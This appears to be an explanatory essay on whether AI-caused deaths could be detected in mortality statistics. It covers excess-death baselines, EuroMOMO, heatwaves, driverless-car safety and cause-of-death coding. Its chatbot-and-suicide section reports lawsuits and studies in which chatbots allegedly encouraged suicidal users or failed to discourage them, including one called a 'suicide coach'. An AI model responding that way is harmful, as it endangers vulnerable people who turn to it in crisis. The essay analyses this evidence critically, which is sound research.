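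Death counts vary more in percentage terms in smaller groups, so the smallest detectable excess rises from 0.8% of deaths worldwide to about 7% of deaths in the county. In absolute terms, it falls from half a million deaths to about 300.

Narrowing the search helps only if the added deaths are concentrated in the chosen group. If AI killed 5,000 Americans in proportion to all other deaths, only about 45 of them would be aged 15 to 24 and about 60 would die on the roads. The increase would not stand out in either group or in the national total.

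The baseline can also be badly wrong in a small group. American road deaths fell by about 500 between 2018 and 2019. An analyst who extended that decline would have expected about 35,400 deaths in 2021, but 43,230 people died. Driverless cars did not cause this false excess of nearly 8,000, which is more than three times the minimum in the table. Road deaths rose sharply during the pandemic and have since fallen for 16 quarters in a row.

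### How weekly monitoring works

Analysts can also look at shorter periods. About 59,500 Americans die in an average week, so 5,000 added deaths in one week would raise that week's total by 8% but the year's total by only 0.16%.

EuroMOMO, a network that monitors deaths in more than two dozen European countries and regions, looks for such short rises. Each country runs the same program on its own death records every week and sends the results to a hub in Denmark. The program uses deaths from all causes because causes take much longer to register than the deaths themselves.

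According to EuroMOMO's *Methods*, the program calculates expected deaths by fitting a straight line for the long-term trend and, where needed, a wave that rises in winter and falls in summer. It normally uses data from the past five years, but only from the spring and autumn weeks (16 to 25 and 37 to 44), when influenza and heatwaves seldom raise mortality. It also leaves out 2020 to 2022. The baseline therefore represents a year without serious epidemics or extreme temperatures, and many winters look like periods of excess deaths by comparison.

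The program then converts the excess into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which deaths exceed the baseline:

z-score = (observed deaths − expected deaths) ÷ standard deviation

If a country expects 10,000 deaths in a week, with a standard deviation of 200, and 10,500 people die, the z-score is 2.5.

According to EuroMOMO's *Frequently asked questions about mortality monitoring*, mortality counts as increased after three consecutive weeks at two or more standard deviations above the baseline, and as substantially increased after three weeks at four or more. Chance alone would push about one week in 44 above two standard deviations, but three in a row would be very rare unless something were affecting all three. A disaster lasting a few days might never meet the three-week rule, though EuroMOMO makes exceptions for very large rises that last only two weeks.

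Late reports are a further difficulty. In France, half of all death reports arrive within three days and nearly 95% within ten, according to *5,764 excess deaths in France during the heat wave* (2026) from Santé publique France, the national public health agency. Analysts correct for late reports as demographers do for unregistered deaths, by dividing the number of deaths reported so far by the share they think have been reported. If they assumed 50% when a public holiday had cut the share to 40%, their estimate would be 20% too low. EuroMOMO allows for weekends and holidays in this correction but still advises caution about the latest three weeks.

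EuroMOMO also analyses age groups separately. A rise among people aged 15 to 44 can be undetectable in the national total, because most deaths are among old people. A small rise at every age, however, can be detectable in the total but not in any one group. The network cannot identify the cause from its own data in either case.

### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off electricity across the island, in some places for months. The official death toll that December was 64. Doctors usually write the immediate medical cause on a death certificate, so a patient whose oxygen machine lost power might be recorded only as a death from lung disease.

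Comparing total deaths with a baseline gave a far higher count. The demographers Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard compared registered deaths from September to December with those in the same months of earlier years and found 1,139 excess deaths.

A team led from Harvard University estimated deaths in 2017 from a household survey instead of the death register. Interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. The households reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year, which implied an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with 8.8 in the same period of 2016. Scaled up to the whole island, the difference came to 4,645 deaths. The interval was very wide because the estimate depended on so few deaths. The households attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

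The government commissioned researchers at George Washington University, who went back to the death register and followed it until February 2018. They predicted deaths from 2010 to 2017 patterns by age, sex and season, and allowed for the roughly 8% of the population that had left the island by the end of the period. They found 2,975 more deaths than expected, an excess of 22%. The government adopted this figure as its official death toll in August 2018.

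| Estimate | Period | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | September–December 2017 | 1,139 | |
| Harvard survey | 20 September–31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| George Washington University | September 2017–February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| The same, ignoring emigration | September 2017–February 2018 | 1,191 | 836–1,544 |

The last two rows use the same death records. Ignoring emigration makes the expected number of deaths too high and hides more than half of the excess. Neither estimate falls within the other's interval.

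Every estimate of the excess was at least 17 times the original official toll. In a population the size of the United States, 2,975 deaths would be less than a fifth of a standard deviation in the annual number of deaths.

### The heatwave of June 2026

Record temperatures across western Europe in late June 2026 caused a sharp rise in deaths. Reuters' *Europe recorded 10,000 excess deaths during late-June heatwave, data show* (2026) reported EuroMOMO's first estimate of 10,650 excess deaths for the week of 22 to 28 June. WTOP News' *Europe’s early heat wave led to a spike in deaths* (2026) later reported 14,260 excess deaths out of 84,583 total deaths, a third more than the first estimate because more records had arrived. The excess was about 20% of the deaths expected that week, but it would add only about 0.4% to a full year's deaths in the same countries.

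France had detailed figures within three weeks. Santé publique France's *Heat Waves and Health* (2026) covers 92 of the country's departments, its main administrative districts, on the days between 17 June and 2 July when each was in a heatwave. The agency collected deaths from about 5,000 municipalities, which account for 84% of the national total, and scaled them up. It calculated expected deaths for each department with a version of the EuroMOMO model:

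21,674 observed deaths − 15,910 expected deaths = 5,764 excess deaths, a P-score of 36%

Assuming shared causes ordinarily move deaths by 2% over a period of this length, the excess would be about 17 standard deviations. The excess stood out more in Île-de-France, the region around Paris, where deaths were 81% above the expected number. Three southern regions with less intense heat had no excess. Brut's *Canicule : "5.764 décès excédentaires" ont été enregistrés* (2026) reported a 55% rise among people aged 45 to 64, a group that usually gets less attention during heatwaves.

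France's August heatwave lasted longer but was much harder to detect. Senior Actu's *Canicules : près de 8 000 morts en excès cet été* gives 16,552 observed deaths against 15,735 expected, an excess of 817. If we again assume 2% variation, that excess is 2.4 standard deviations. A baseline 5% too low would explain nearly all of it.

These are observed excesses. Researchers can also model heat deaths without counting any from the summer in question. They take the relationship between temperature and deaths in past years and apply it to the new temperatures. Both kinds of estimate exist for England:

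| Period | Modelled heat deaths | Observed heat-associated deaths, England |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | About 3,039, England | 1,504 (936–2,072) |
| Late May 2026 | 553 (426–704), England and Wales | 792 |
| Late June 2026 | 2,183 (1,582–2,724), England and Wales | 2,401 |

The 2025 figures come from the UK Health Security Agency's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026). The agency observed 1,535 fewer deaths than its model predicted. The modelled figures for 2026 come from *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* (2026), and the observed figures, which are still provisional, come from Xinhua's *Heat-related deaths in England reach record high this year* (2026).

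In 2025 the model predicted twice as many deaths as the agency observed, possibly because people had adapted to summer heat since the years the model was based on. In May 2026 the other model's estimate was too low, even though it also covered Wales and a longer period. People may have been unprepared for a heatwave in May.

A model of AI deaths could go wrong in the same way. If researchers multiplied the number of people using an AI system by an assumed risk per user, they would get an estimated death toll even if no one had died. They could test that estimate only by comparing it with observed deaths.

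### The rule of three and driverless cars

Some harms are so rare that analysts may find no deaths from them. Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial has a small probability p of causing a death, the chance of no deaths in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a risk higher than about 3/n would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time.

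Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assess 10,000 patients and the system causes no deaths. The risk of death per patient could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If doctors then used the system for a billion patients, a risk that high would mean 300,000 deaths. A trial without deaths therefore doesn't rule out a very large number of deaths once a product is widely used.

The rule is even less reassuring about disasters. Ten years without an AI-caused pandemic would put the upper limit on the annual risk at about 30%, or 26% with the exact formula. Both figures assume the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful when the technology changes quickly.

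Driverless cars have a much longer record, but deaths are rare on that scale too. NHTSA estimates that American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. At the national rate, human drivers would have had:

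270 million × 1.10 ÷ 100 million = 2.97 deaths

If Waymo's cars had caused no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 ÷ 270 million, or 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the human rate. Even that record would barely be enough to show that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes motorways, rural roads and drunk drivers, whereas Waymo operates mostly on city streets. Analysts must also decide which deaths to count. If a speeding driver hits a line of stopped cars that includes an empty Waymo, and someone dies, the death would be included in a count of all fatal crashes involving Waymo but not in a count of deaths caused by its driving.

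Detecting a difference in death rates would take many more miles of driving. If driverless cars halved the human death rate, it would take about 2.4 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they reduced the rate by a fifth, it would take about 17 billion. Both figures assume that the human rate is known exactly and that the number of deaths varies only by chance.

Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths because they are much more common. Waymo's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Suppose those drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo would have had 180, and that number would typically vary by about 13 due to chance. The reduction would almost certainly be between 79% and 85%, apart from any error in the human comparison. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and deaths may not fall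 by the same proportion as injuries, since fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds.

National road statistics would be almost useless for judging whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, more than 12,000 times Waymo's total distance. If its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have caused about 30 deaths over several years, far fewer than the 2,400 in a single year that an analyst could expect to detect.

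### The costs of narrowing

The more groups an analyst searches, the more false alarms there will be. Dividing American deaths by 50 states, six age groups and ten causes gives 3,000 groups. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 150 of them would appear unusual in a year when nothing had happened, and about 75 of those would show a rise in deaths.

NHTSA estimates that road deaths in the first quarter of 2026 fell by 4.3% nationally compared with a year earlier, but rose by 31% in Mississippi, from 123 to 161, and by 25% in Pennsylvania, from 178 to 223. Each rise is a little over two standard deviations if chance is the only source of variation. Among 50 states and the District of Columbia, chance alone should produce about one rise of that size, so two are not surprising. The largest percentage increase was 167% in the District of Columbia, where estimated deaths rose from three to eight.

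One remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 3,000 strata, this raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 standard deviations to about 4.3 and increases the minimum detectable increment in each stratum by more than 80%. Among Americans aged 15 to 24, that minimum would rise from about 1,600 deaths to 2,900. Testing every stratum therefore cancels part of the advantage of having fewer background deaths in each one.

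Errors in the recorded cause create a different problem. Coroners might record 1,000 deaths a year from a certain cause and then, after newspapers report a link with AI, begin to recognise 100 more that they would previously have put in another category. Recorded deaths from that cause would rise by 10% even though no more people had died. *Excess mortality in Europe estimated by EuroMOMO during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that, in a pandemic, all-cause excess mortality is a more complete and robust measure than deaths from a specific cause. Analysts looking for a smaller harm may have to use specific causes, but they can check whether deaths in related categories fell by a similar amount.

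Injury deaths also take longer to report than most others, because officials often have to investigate them. Deaths among Americans aged 15 to 24 fell by 2,203 between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 count is provisional, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that the final number of injury deaths will probably be higher. An analyst who compared the two years too early could mistake missing reports for a fall in deaths, or overlook a real increase.

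The most tempting mistake is to choose the group after seeing the results. An analyst who noticed the rise in Mississippi could narrow it to young men, then to the worst month, and present the result as a single test. The 5% false-alarm rate would no longer apply, because the analyst would have reported a different group if deaths had risen there instead. An analyst could also choose the baseline after seeing the results. Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity of excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, point out that researchers often choose their method and reference years arbitrarily, without testing how much the choice affects the result.

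Analysts can avoid this by publishing the group, period, baseline and alarm level before the data arrive. If they find an unexpected rise later, they can still investigate it, but they need new data to test it. A rise among young men in one state in 2031 would be much more convincing if the same group also had more deaths in 2032, or in other states where people had started using the same AI system.

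## Chatbots and suicide as a worked case

Suicides that families blame on chatbots are among the best-known deaths linked to AI. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and hundreds of thousands of people die by suicide every year, so many chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on suicide risk. An analyst has to begin by estimating how many.

### Suicides among users by coincidence

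Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, cite a figure of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI makes. WHO estimates that about 720,000 people a year die by suicide, according to Fortune (2025), which is roughly 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's users die at that rate and the chatbot has no effect:

900 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 suicides a year, or about 1,550 a week

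Even if each of these people opened ChatGPT on only one random day a week, two in seven of them, or about 23,000 a year, would have used it in the last two days of their lives. A conversation just before a death is therefore weak evidence on its own that the chatbot caused the death, although what the chatbot wrote may be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made almost the same calculation on *The Tucker Carlson Show* on 10 September 2025. He said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so, "assuming this is right", 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). WHO's figure works out to about 13,800 suicides a week, which would lower his result to 1,380.

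The two estimates are close because both multiply a suicide rate by a number of users, so they do not confirm each other. Neither includes any observed deaths. Altman also said that these people had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that it probably hadn't saved them, but this was a guess too.

Neither figure measures harm or help, because both leave out any suicides that chatbots cause or prevent. If ChatGPT raised or lowered every user's risk by 5%, about 4,000 more or fewer users would die each year, but the calculation would still give 81,000. To find the difference, an analyst would need to know how many users actually died.

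The world average may also be the wrong rate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, which would be 162 million people. The American suicide rate in 2024 was 14.4 per 100,000 (American Association of Suicidology, *U.S.A. Suicide*, 2026). At that rate, about 23,300 American users would die by suicide each year, or 450 a week.

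OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people a week, almost 900 for every coincidental suicide. The figure does not count deaths, suicide attempts or harmful replies. Multiplying it by 52 would not give the number of people per year, because the same person can appear in many weeks.

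A figure of 0.15% could arise even if chatbots had no effect. In a government survey for 2024, about 1% of Americans aged 12 and over reported attempting suicide in the past year, and many more people think about suicide than attempt it. The figure is also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI has warned. If the company wrongly identified one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 450,000 people, a third of the weekly total.

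### Identified deaths and lawsuits

The public record of individual cases is tiny by comparison. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases, all published between September 2025 and January 2026.

The review reports suicide deaths in 35 of 61 entries, which its abstract calls cases. The entries must be articles, since there were only 36 cases, and several articles may describe the same death. Fewer than 35 people therefore died by suicide, and some of the 36 cases involved psychiatric hospitalisation or other harm instead.

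The researchers did not try to verify the cases. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 entries, and police or medical documents in only one. Four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what happened. The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 entries about minors and 17 of the 35 about adults. Journalists may be especially likely to cover a child's death, so this difference does not mean that chatbots are more dangerous to minors.

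Morrin and colleagues used a different source, a website form run by a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them or someone close to them. Of 185 usable reports, four described a suicide. The reports were voluntary and unverified. Some of the deaths may also have been in the news, so adding the four to the review's total could count some of them twice.

Lawsuits have brought many of the cases to public attention. The review recorded information about legal action for 45 articles, 42 of which mentioned a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. According to PolitiFact, they allege that ChatGPT was their son's "suicide coach". In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits were filed against the company that month,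 four of them over suicides.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused a death. The number of lawsuits depends on whether relatives find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and decide to sue, so it does not measure how many deaths chatbots have caused.

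### More harm or more use

A rise in reported cases can mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations. They estimate the amount of harm in two periods and the amount of exposure, meaning opportunities for the harm to occur. Then they compare the harm per exposure:

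| Harm per exposure | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Falling | Mitigating | Receding |

They leave a trend unclassified if the data are too poor or the change is too small.

Their case study covers conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harm if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The researchers estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that OpenAI's 0.15% figure applied to every chatbot throughout that period. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate that about 60% of the replies were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

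| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with poor replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with poor replies | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The result is "mitigating". Each conversation became safer, but there were so many more of them that total harm increased. The trend was mitigating in 59% of simulations that allowed for errors in the estimates, escalating in 10% and unclassifiable in the rest.

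The direction of the trend is more credible than the totals. OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations, so the share of poor replies in ordinary ones was probably lower. If the tests exaggerated that share equally in both years, the comparison would still hold. But the calculation treats character chatbots the same as ChatGPT, and these chatbots are popular with teenagers and may behave quite differently.

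News databases would have given a very different impression. The researchers searched one run by the OECD and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, the remaining entries described one person in 2024 and four in 2025.

The case study counts conversations, so it doesn't give a number of deaths. If one in 100,000 of the 4 million poor conversations in 2025 led to a suicide, there would have been 40 deaths, and if one in 1,000 did, 4,000. Both rates are invented, and the case study gives no way to choose between them.

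### What American suicide totals could reveal

The United States counts suicides well enough to test for a large effect. The figures up to 2023 come from Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, and the provisional count for 2025 from Ahmad and colleagues:

| Year | Suicides | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 48,183 | +2,204 |
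| 2022 | 49,476 | +1,293 |
| 2023 | 49,316 | −160 |
| 2024 | 48,824 | −492 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 48,789 | −35 |

Late reports could easily erase the fall in 2025, since an increase of less than 0.1% would be enough.

From 2004 to 2023, the number of suicides in a year typically differed by about 600 from the average of the years before and after. Dividing by √1.5, as before, gives an ordinary variation of about 490, or 1%. The fall of 492 in 2024 is therefore about one standard deviation and needs no special explanation. With a perfect baseline, the minimum detectable increment is 2.80 × 490, or about 1,400 suicides a year.

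The percentages are larger for teenagers. The American Association of Suicidology's yearly rates for ages 15 to 24 imply an ordinary variation of about 3.5%. Chance explains part of that, and shared causes account for about 3.2%. If those causes affect everyone aged 10 to 19 equally, the yearly number of suicides in that group, which was 2,593 in 2024, has a standard deviation of about 98.

The last column of this table adds an assumed baseline error of 3%:

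| Group | Suicides in 2024 | Smallest detectable increase, perfect baseline | With 3% baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 48,824 | 1,400 (2.8%) | 4,300 (9%) |
| Ages 10–19 | 2,593 | 280 (11%) | 350 (14%) |

An additional 1,400 deaths would mean a 6% higher risk for the 162 million Americans who use ChatGPT weekly. The increase in risk would have to be larger for teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. If those teenagers otherwise had an average risk, companions would have to raise it by about 21% to add 280 deaths.

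A baseline error of 3% may be too low an estimate. Suicides grew by about 1,120 a year between 2003 and 2018. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected 55,100 in 2024, almost 6,300 more than occurred, and might have credited chatbots with saving thousands of lives. The suicide rate among 15- to 19-year-olds rose by 18% between 2016 and 2017 (Curtin and Garnett, 2023, *Suicide and Homicide Death Rates Among Youth and Young Adults Aged 10–24*). ChatGPT did not exist until 2022, but if the same rise had happened in 2025, many people would have blamed chatbots.

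Suicides among younger children currently pose the same problem. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Number of preteen suicides continues to climb in U.S* (2026) reports 194 suicides at ages 8 to 12 in 2025, the most since at least 2001. That is a warning sign, but the rate had been growing by an average of 8.2% a year since 2008. A researcher would need to show that it had risen above that trend before looking for a new cause.

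Emergency departments provide faster evidence and far larger numbers. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, analysed records that hospitals usually send within a day. Visits for suspected attempts fell from 16.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 15.5 in 2025. Adolescents had the largest fall, but part of it reversed in 2025:

| Ages 12–17 | Suspected attempts a month | All emergency visits a month | Attempts per 10,000 visits |
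|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,800 | 381,394 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 3,225 | 440,170 | 73.3 |
| 2025 | 3,295 | 417,568 | 78.9 |

The last column rises by 8% between 2024 and 2025, mostly because visits for all reasons fell by 5%. Suspected attempts themselves rose by only 2%. Among children aged 11 and under, however, suspected attempts rose by 15%, from 182 to 209 a month. The records do not cover chatbot use, so they cannot be used to link any of these increases to AI.

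### Robin Williams and *13 Reasons Why*

Researchers have looked for this kind of effect after a celebrity's suicide and after the release of a television series about suicide. Both events had a clear date, which made the search much easier than it would be for chatbots.

The actor Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams in the US*, fitted a seasonal model to monthly suicides. It predicted 16,849 from August to December, but 18,690 people died, an excess of 1,841. That is 10.9% of the expected number. (The paper's own figure of 9.85% is the excess as a share of observed suicides.)

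The effect is almost invisible in the annual totals. There were 42,826 suicides in 2014, only 155 more than the average of 2013 and 2015. Without the estimated excess, the 2014 total would have been 40,985. Suicides would then have fallen in 2014, the only annual fall between 2003 and 2018, and risen by 3,200 in 2015. Perhaps the higher risk lasted into 2015. If not, the model probably predicted too few deaths for 2014, which would make the true excess smaller.

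Some effect still seems likely. Suicides by the method described in the news reports rose by 32% and those by other methods by 3%, a difference that an overall baseline set too low would not explain. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, also found that suicides rose by an average of 13% in the weeks after reports of celebrity suicides.

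The evidence for the television series is weaker. Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, on 31 March 2017. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates in the United States* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) found that the suicide rate at ages 10 to 17 was 28.9% above the predicted level in April. It estimated 195 additional suicides by the end of the year. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated 94 additional suicides at ages 10 to 19 from April to June, an increase of 13.3%.

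Daniel Romer reanalysed the first team's data in 2020, after removing the national trend and the tendency of each month's rate to resemble the previous month's. The increase among boys was no greater in April than in March, before the series was released, and he found no effect in later months. Teenage suicide had been rising for years, so the estimate depended heavily on how each researcher projected the trend forward.

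Even 195 deaths would be below the 280 an analyst could expect to detect in a year's total for teenagers. Chatbots have no single release date that would let researchers use monthly data in the same way. People adopted them over several years, and the companies kept changing how the chatbots respond.

### What a flat total leaves open

American suicides fell slightly while chatbot use grew enormously, which is useful evidence against a very large harm. The exposure figures from Mengesha and colleagues imply roughly 100 million more weekly users in an average week of 2025 than in 2024. At the national rate, about 14,400 of those people would die by suicide each year. If chatbots had quickly raised their risk by half, there would have been about 7,200 more deaths in 2025, and something else would have had to prevent almost exactly that many to keep the total flat.

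A 5% increase in risk would add only 720 deaths, which other changes can easily mask. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes several such changes. Suicides with firearms reached a record in 2024 while those by other methods fell. The 988 crisis line, which opened nationally in 2022, had received more than 19 million calls, texts and chats by October 2025. Coroners may also record some suicides as accidental overdoses, and how often they do this could change.

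Suicides fell by about 500 in 2024, which would be consistent with chatbots having no effect. It would be equally consistent with a hypothetical case in which chatbots caused 600 deaths and prevented 400, while better crisis services and other changes prevented 700.

Suicide rates can also move in opposite directions in different groups. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* found that rates at ages 10 to 24 fell between 2021 and 2024, mainly among boys and young men, while rates among girls did not change significantly. Harm to a small group, such as teenagers who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot, could grow while the total for all young people fell.

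### Studies that could find an effect

A better study would link chatbot records to deaths. With users' consent or strong privacy protection, researchers could match accounts to the National Death Index, which American researchers use to find out whether and how study participants have died. They could then count suicides among users directly.

Such a study would need about 784 expected suicides to detect a 10% increase in risk, because 2.80 × √784 is 10% of 784. At the American rate, that means following 5.4 million users for a year. Detecting a 5% increase would take about 22 million. These numbers assume that researchers know exactly how many users would have died without chatbots, which they don't. Lonely or depressed people may use chatbots more, so heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbots were helping them.

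Comparing each person with their own past would reduce that problem. Researchers could see whether people who died had used a chatbot more in their last week than in earlier weeks. This controls for lasting traits, such as a long history of depression, but not for a sudden crisis that made someone both turn to the chatbot and become suicidal.

The most convincing study would randomize who gets a new safeguard first. Suppose OpenAI developed a better way of responding to suicidal users and gave it to a random half of American accounts a year before the rest. About 243,000 American users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If 0.5% of them would ordinarily die by suicide within a year (an assumption), each half would have about 600 deaths. Researchers could expect to detect a difference of about 16%, and probably a smaller one if they also counted emergency visits for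 suicide attempts.

Random assignment would make the two groups alike in loneliness, illness and everything else, apart from chance differences. The trial would measure how many deaths the safeguard prevented compared with the older version of ChatGPT. It could not show how many of those users would have died if they had never had a chatbot.

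## Deciding whether AI caused an excess

Suppose American deaths in 2033 are 60,000 above the baseline. An analyst could detect an excess that large, but the death records would probably not mention AI, so the analyst would need other evidence to link the deaths to it.

### What death certificates record

The doctor who certifies a death lists the conditions that led to it, and coders then select one as the underlying cause. WHO's *Cause of death* defines this as the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death or, for a fatal injury, the circumstances of the accident or violence. An international conference agreed in 1948 to use this single cause in the main statistics. If an AI tool misses a stroke on a brain scan and the patient dies, the underlying cause is still the stroke.

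Many countries code deaths with ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Its codes for malfunctioning medical devices are grouped by medical specialty, as the NHS's *Chapter XX External causes of morbidity and mortality* shows. Coders could use Y78, the code for radiological devices, both for deaths involving a scanner with faulty AI software and for deaths involving one with a broken X-ray tube. If the software worked as its developers intended but missed a tumour, coders would probably record only the cancer.

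The newer ICD-11 has extension codes, extra labels that describe how something happened. Find-A-Code's *Aspects of incidents related to devices* includes "Computer software problem" but has no entry for AI. Find-A-Code's *Vehicle user role of person injured in transport event* has no separate role for the passenger of a driverless car. Find-A-Code's *Proximal risk-factors for intentional self-harm* includes relationship conflicts and problems at school among its main risk factors, but not chatbots.

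Adding an AI label to these lists would not change the standard death tables. Find-A-Code's *X* instructs coders never to use extension codes for primary classification or tabulation.

A dedicated code for deaths caused by AI is possible in principle. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Center for Health Statistics created codes for deaths from terrorism, which coders use only when federal investigators have classed the event as terrorism. An AI code would likewise depend on someone investigating the death. Members of the public can propose new American diagnosis codes, according to CDC's *ICD-10-CM Proposal Process*, but those codes are for medical records. American death statistics use the international list instead.

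### Linking a rise to AI

A cause must come before its effect, so timing is most useful for ruling AI out. The 2017 jump in American teenagers' suicide rate, for example, came before ChatGPT existed. A rise that begins just after a product launch is only weak evidence that the product caused it, because many other things change in the same months.

If AI is responsible, deaths should usually rise most where people use it most. Researchers call this a dose-response relationship. It can mislead when heavy users were already at higher risk, as lonely chatbot users may be.

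Difference-in-differences is a method that compares changes instead of levels, which removes any lasting difference between two places. In this invented example, one region starts using AI to dispatch ambulances at the beginning of 2031 and a similar region does not:

| | Deaths in 2030 | Deaths in 2031 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with AI dispatch from 2031 | 10,000 | 10,600 | +6% |
| Region without it | 8,000 | 8,240 | +3% |

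Without AI, deaths in the first region would presumably also have risen by 3%, to 10,300. The estimated effect is therefore 300 added deaths, or 2.9% more than expected. Simply comparing 2030 with 2031 would have given an estimate of 600.

With counts this small, chance gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 2.1%, so the 300 deaths could easily be due to chance. If 20 such pairs of regions showed the same average effect, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.5%, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Different adoption years also help, because a heatwave might explain a rise in one region in 2031, but not rises across several regions over five years that each began when the region adopted the system.

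The method assumes that the two regions would have followed the same trend without AI. Analysts can check whether the trends matched in earlier years, but the regions might still have diverged in 2031 for some other reason. The method also requires places without the system, which are scarce for a product like ChatGPT that reached most of the world almost at once.

A study of air pollution offers an unusually thorough example of this kind of reasoning. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, powers its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements to test whether the turbines had raised levels of nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas.

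The timing of the increase in nitrogen dioxide is consistent with the turbines causing it. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, but the increase stayed small until the fleet expanded in spring 2026. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50% higher than in the same months of the two previous years. Each additional 100 megawatts of turbines without a catalytic filter was associated with a rise of about 7% of the earlier level.

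The researchers then checked places and times where the increase should not have appeared. None of 655 other urban locations in the United States had such an unusual increase, and the site had shown no significant change between 2024 and 2025. The added gas also extended downwind. Two nearby power stations could have produced the increase only if they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did.

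Together these checks leave little doubt that the turbines caused the extra nitrogen dioxide. Deaths from pollution are harder to trace because they may occur years later and hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a satellite can measure a gas every hour above its source.

### Investigating individual deaths

For a rare harm, the best evidence may come from individual cases. Reports of device failures, unlike death certificates, can list AI as a cause. In an example from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's coding guide (IMDRF, 2026), AI software for chest X-rays fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who becomes much sicker and needs intensive care.

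Investigators in the example review the software's logs and information from the hospital. They find that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the fault appeared only in version 2.3. The report therefore includes two codes for AI training or validation, C1010 for the finding and D19 for the conclusion.

If the patient had died, the logs could have proved that the software missed the pneumonia. They could not have proved that a correct alert would have saved the patient's life. For a group of similar patients, a simple formula gives the share of deaths that the error caused:

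Share caused by the error = (risk of death with the error − risk without it) ÷ risk with the error

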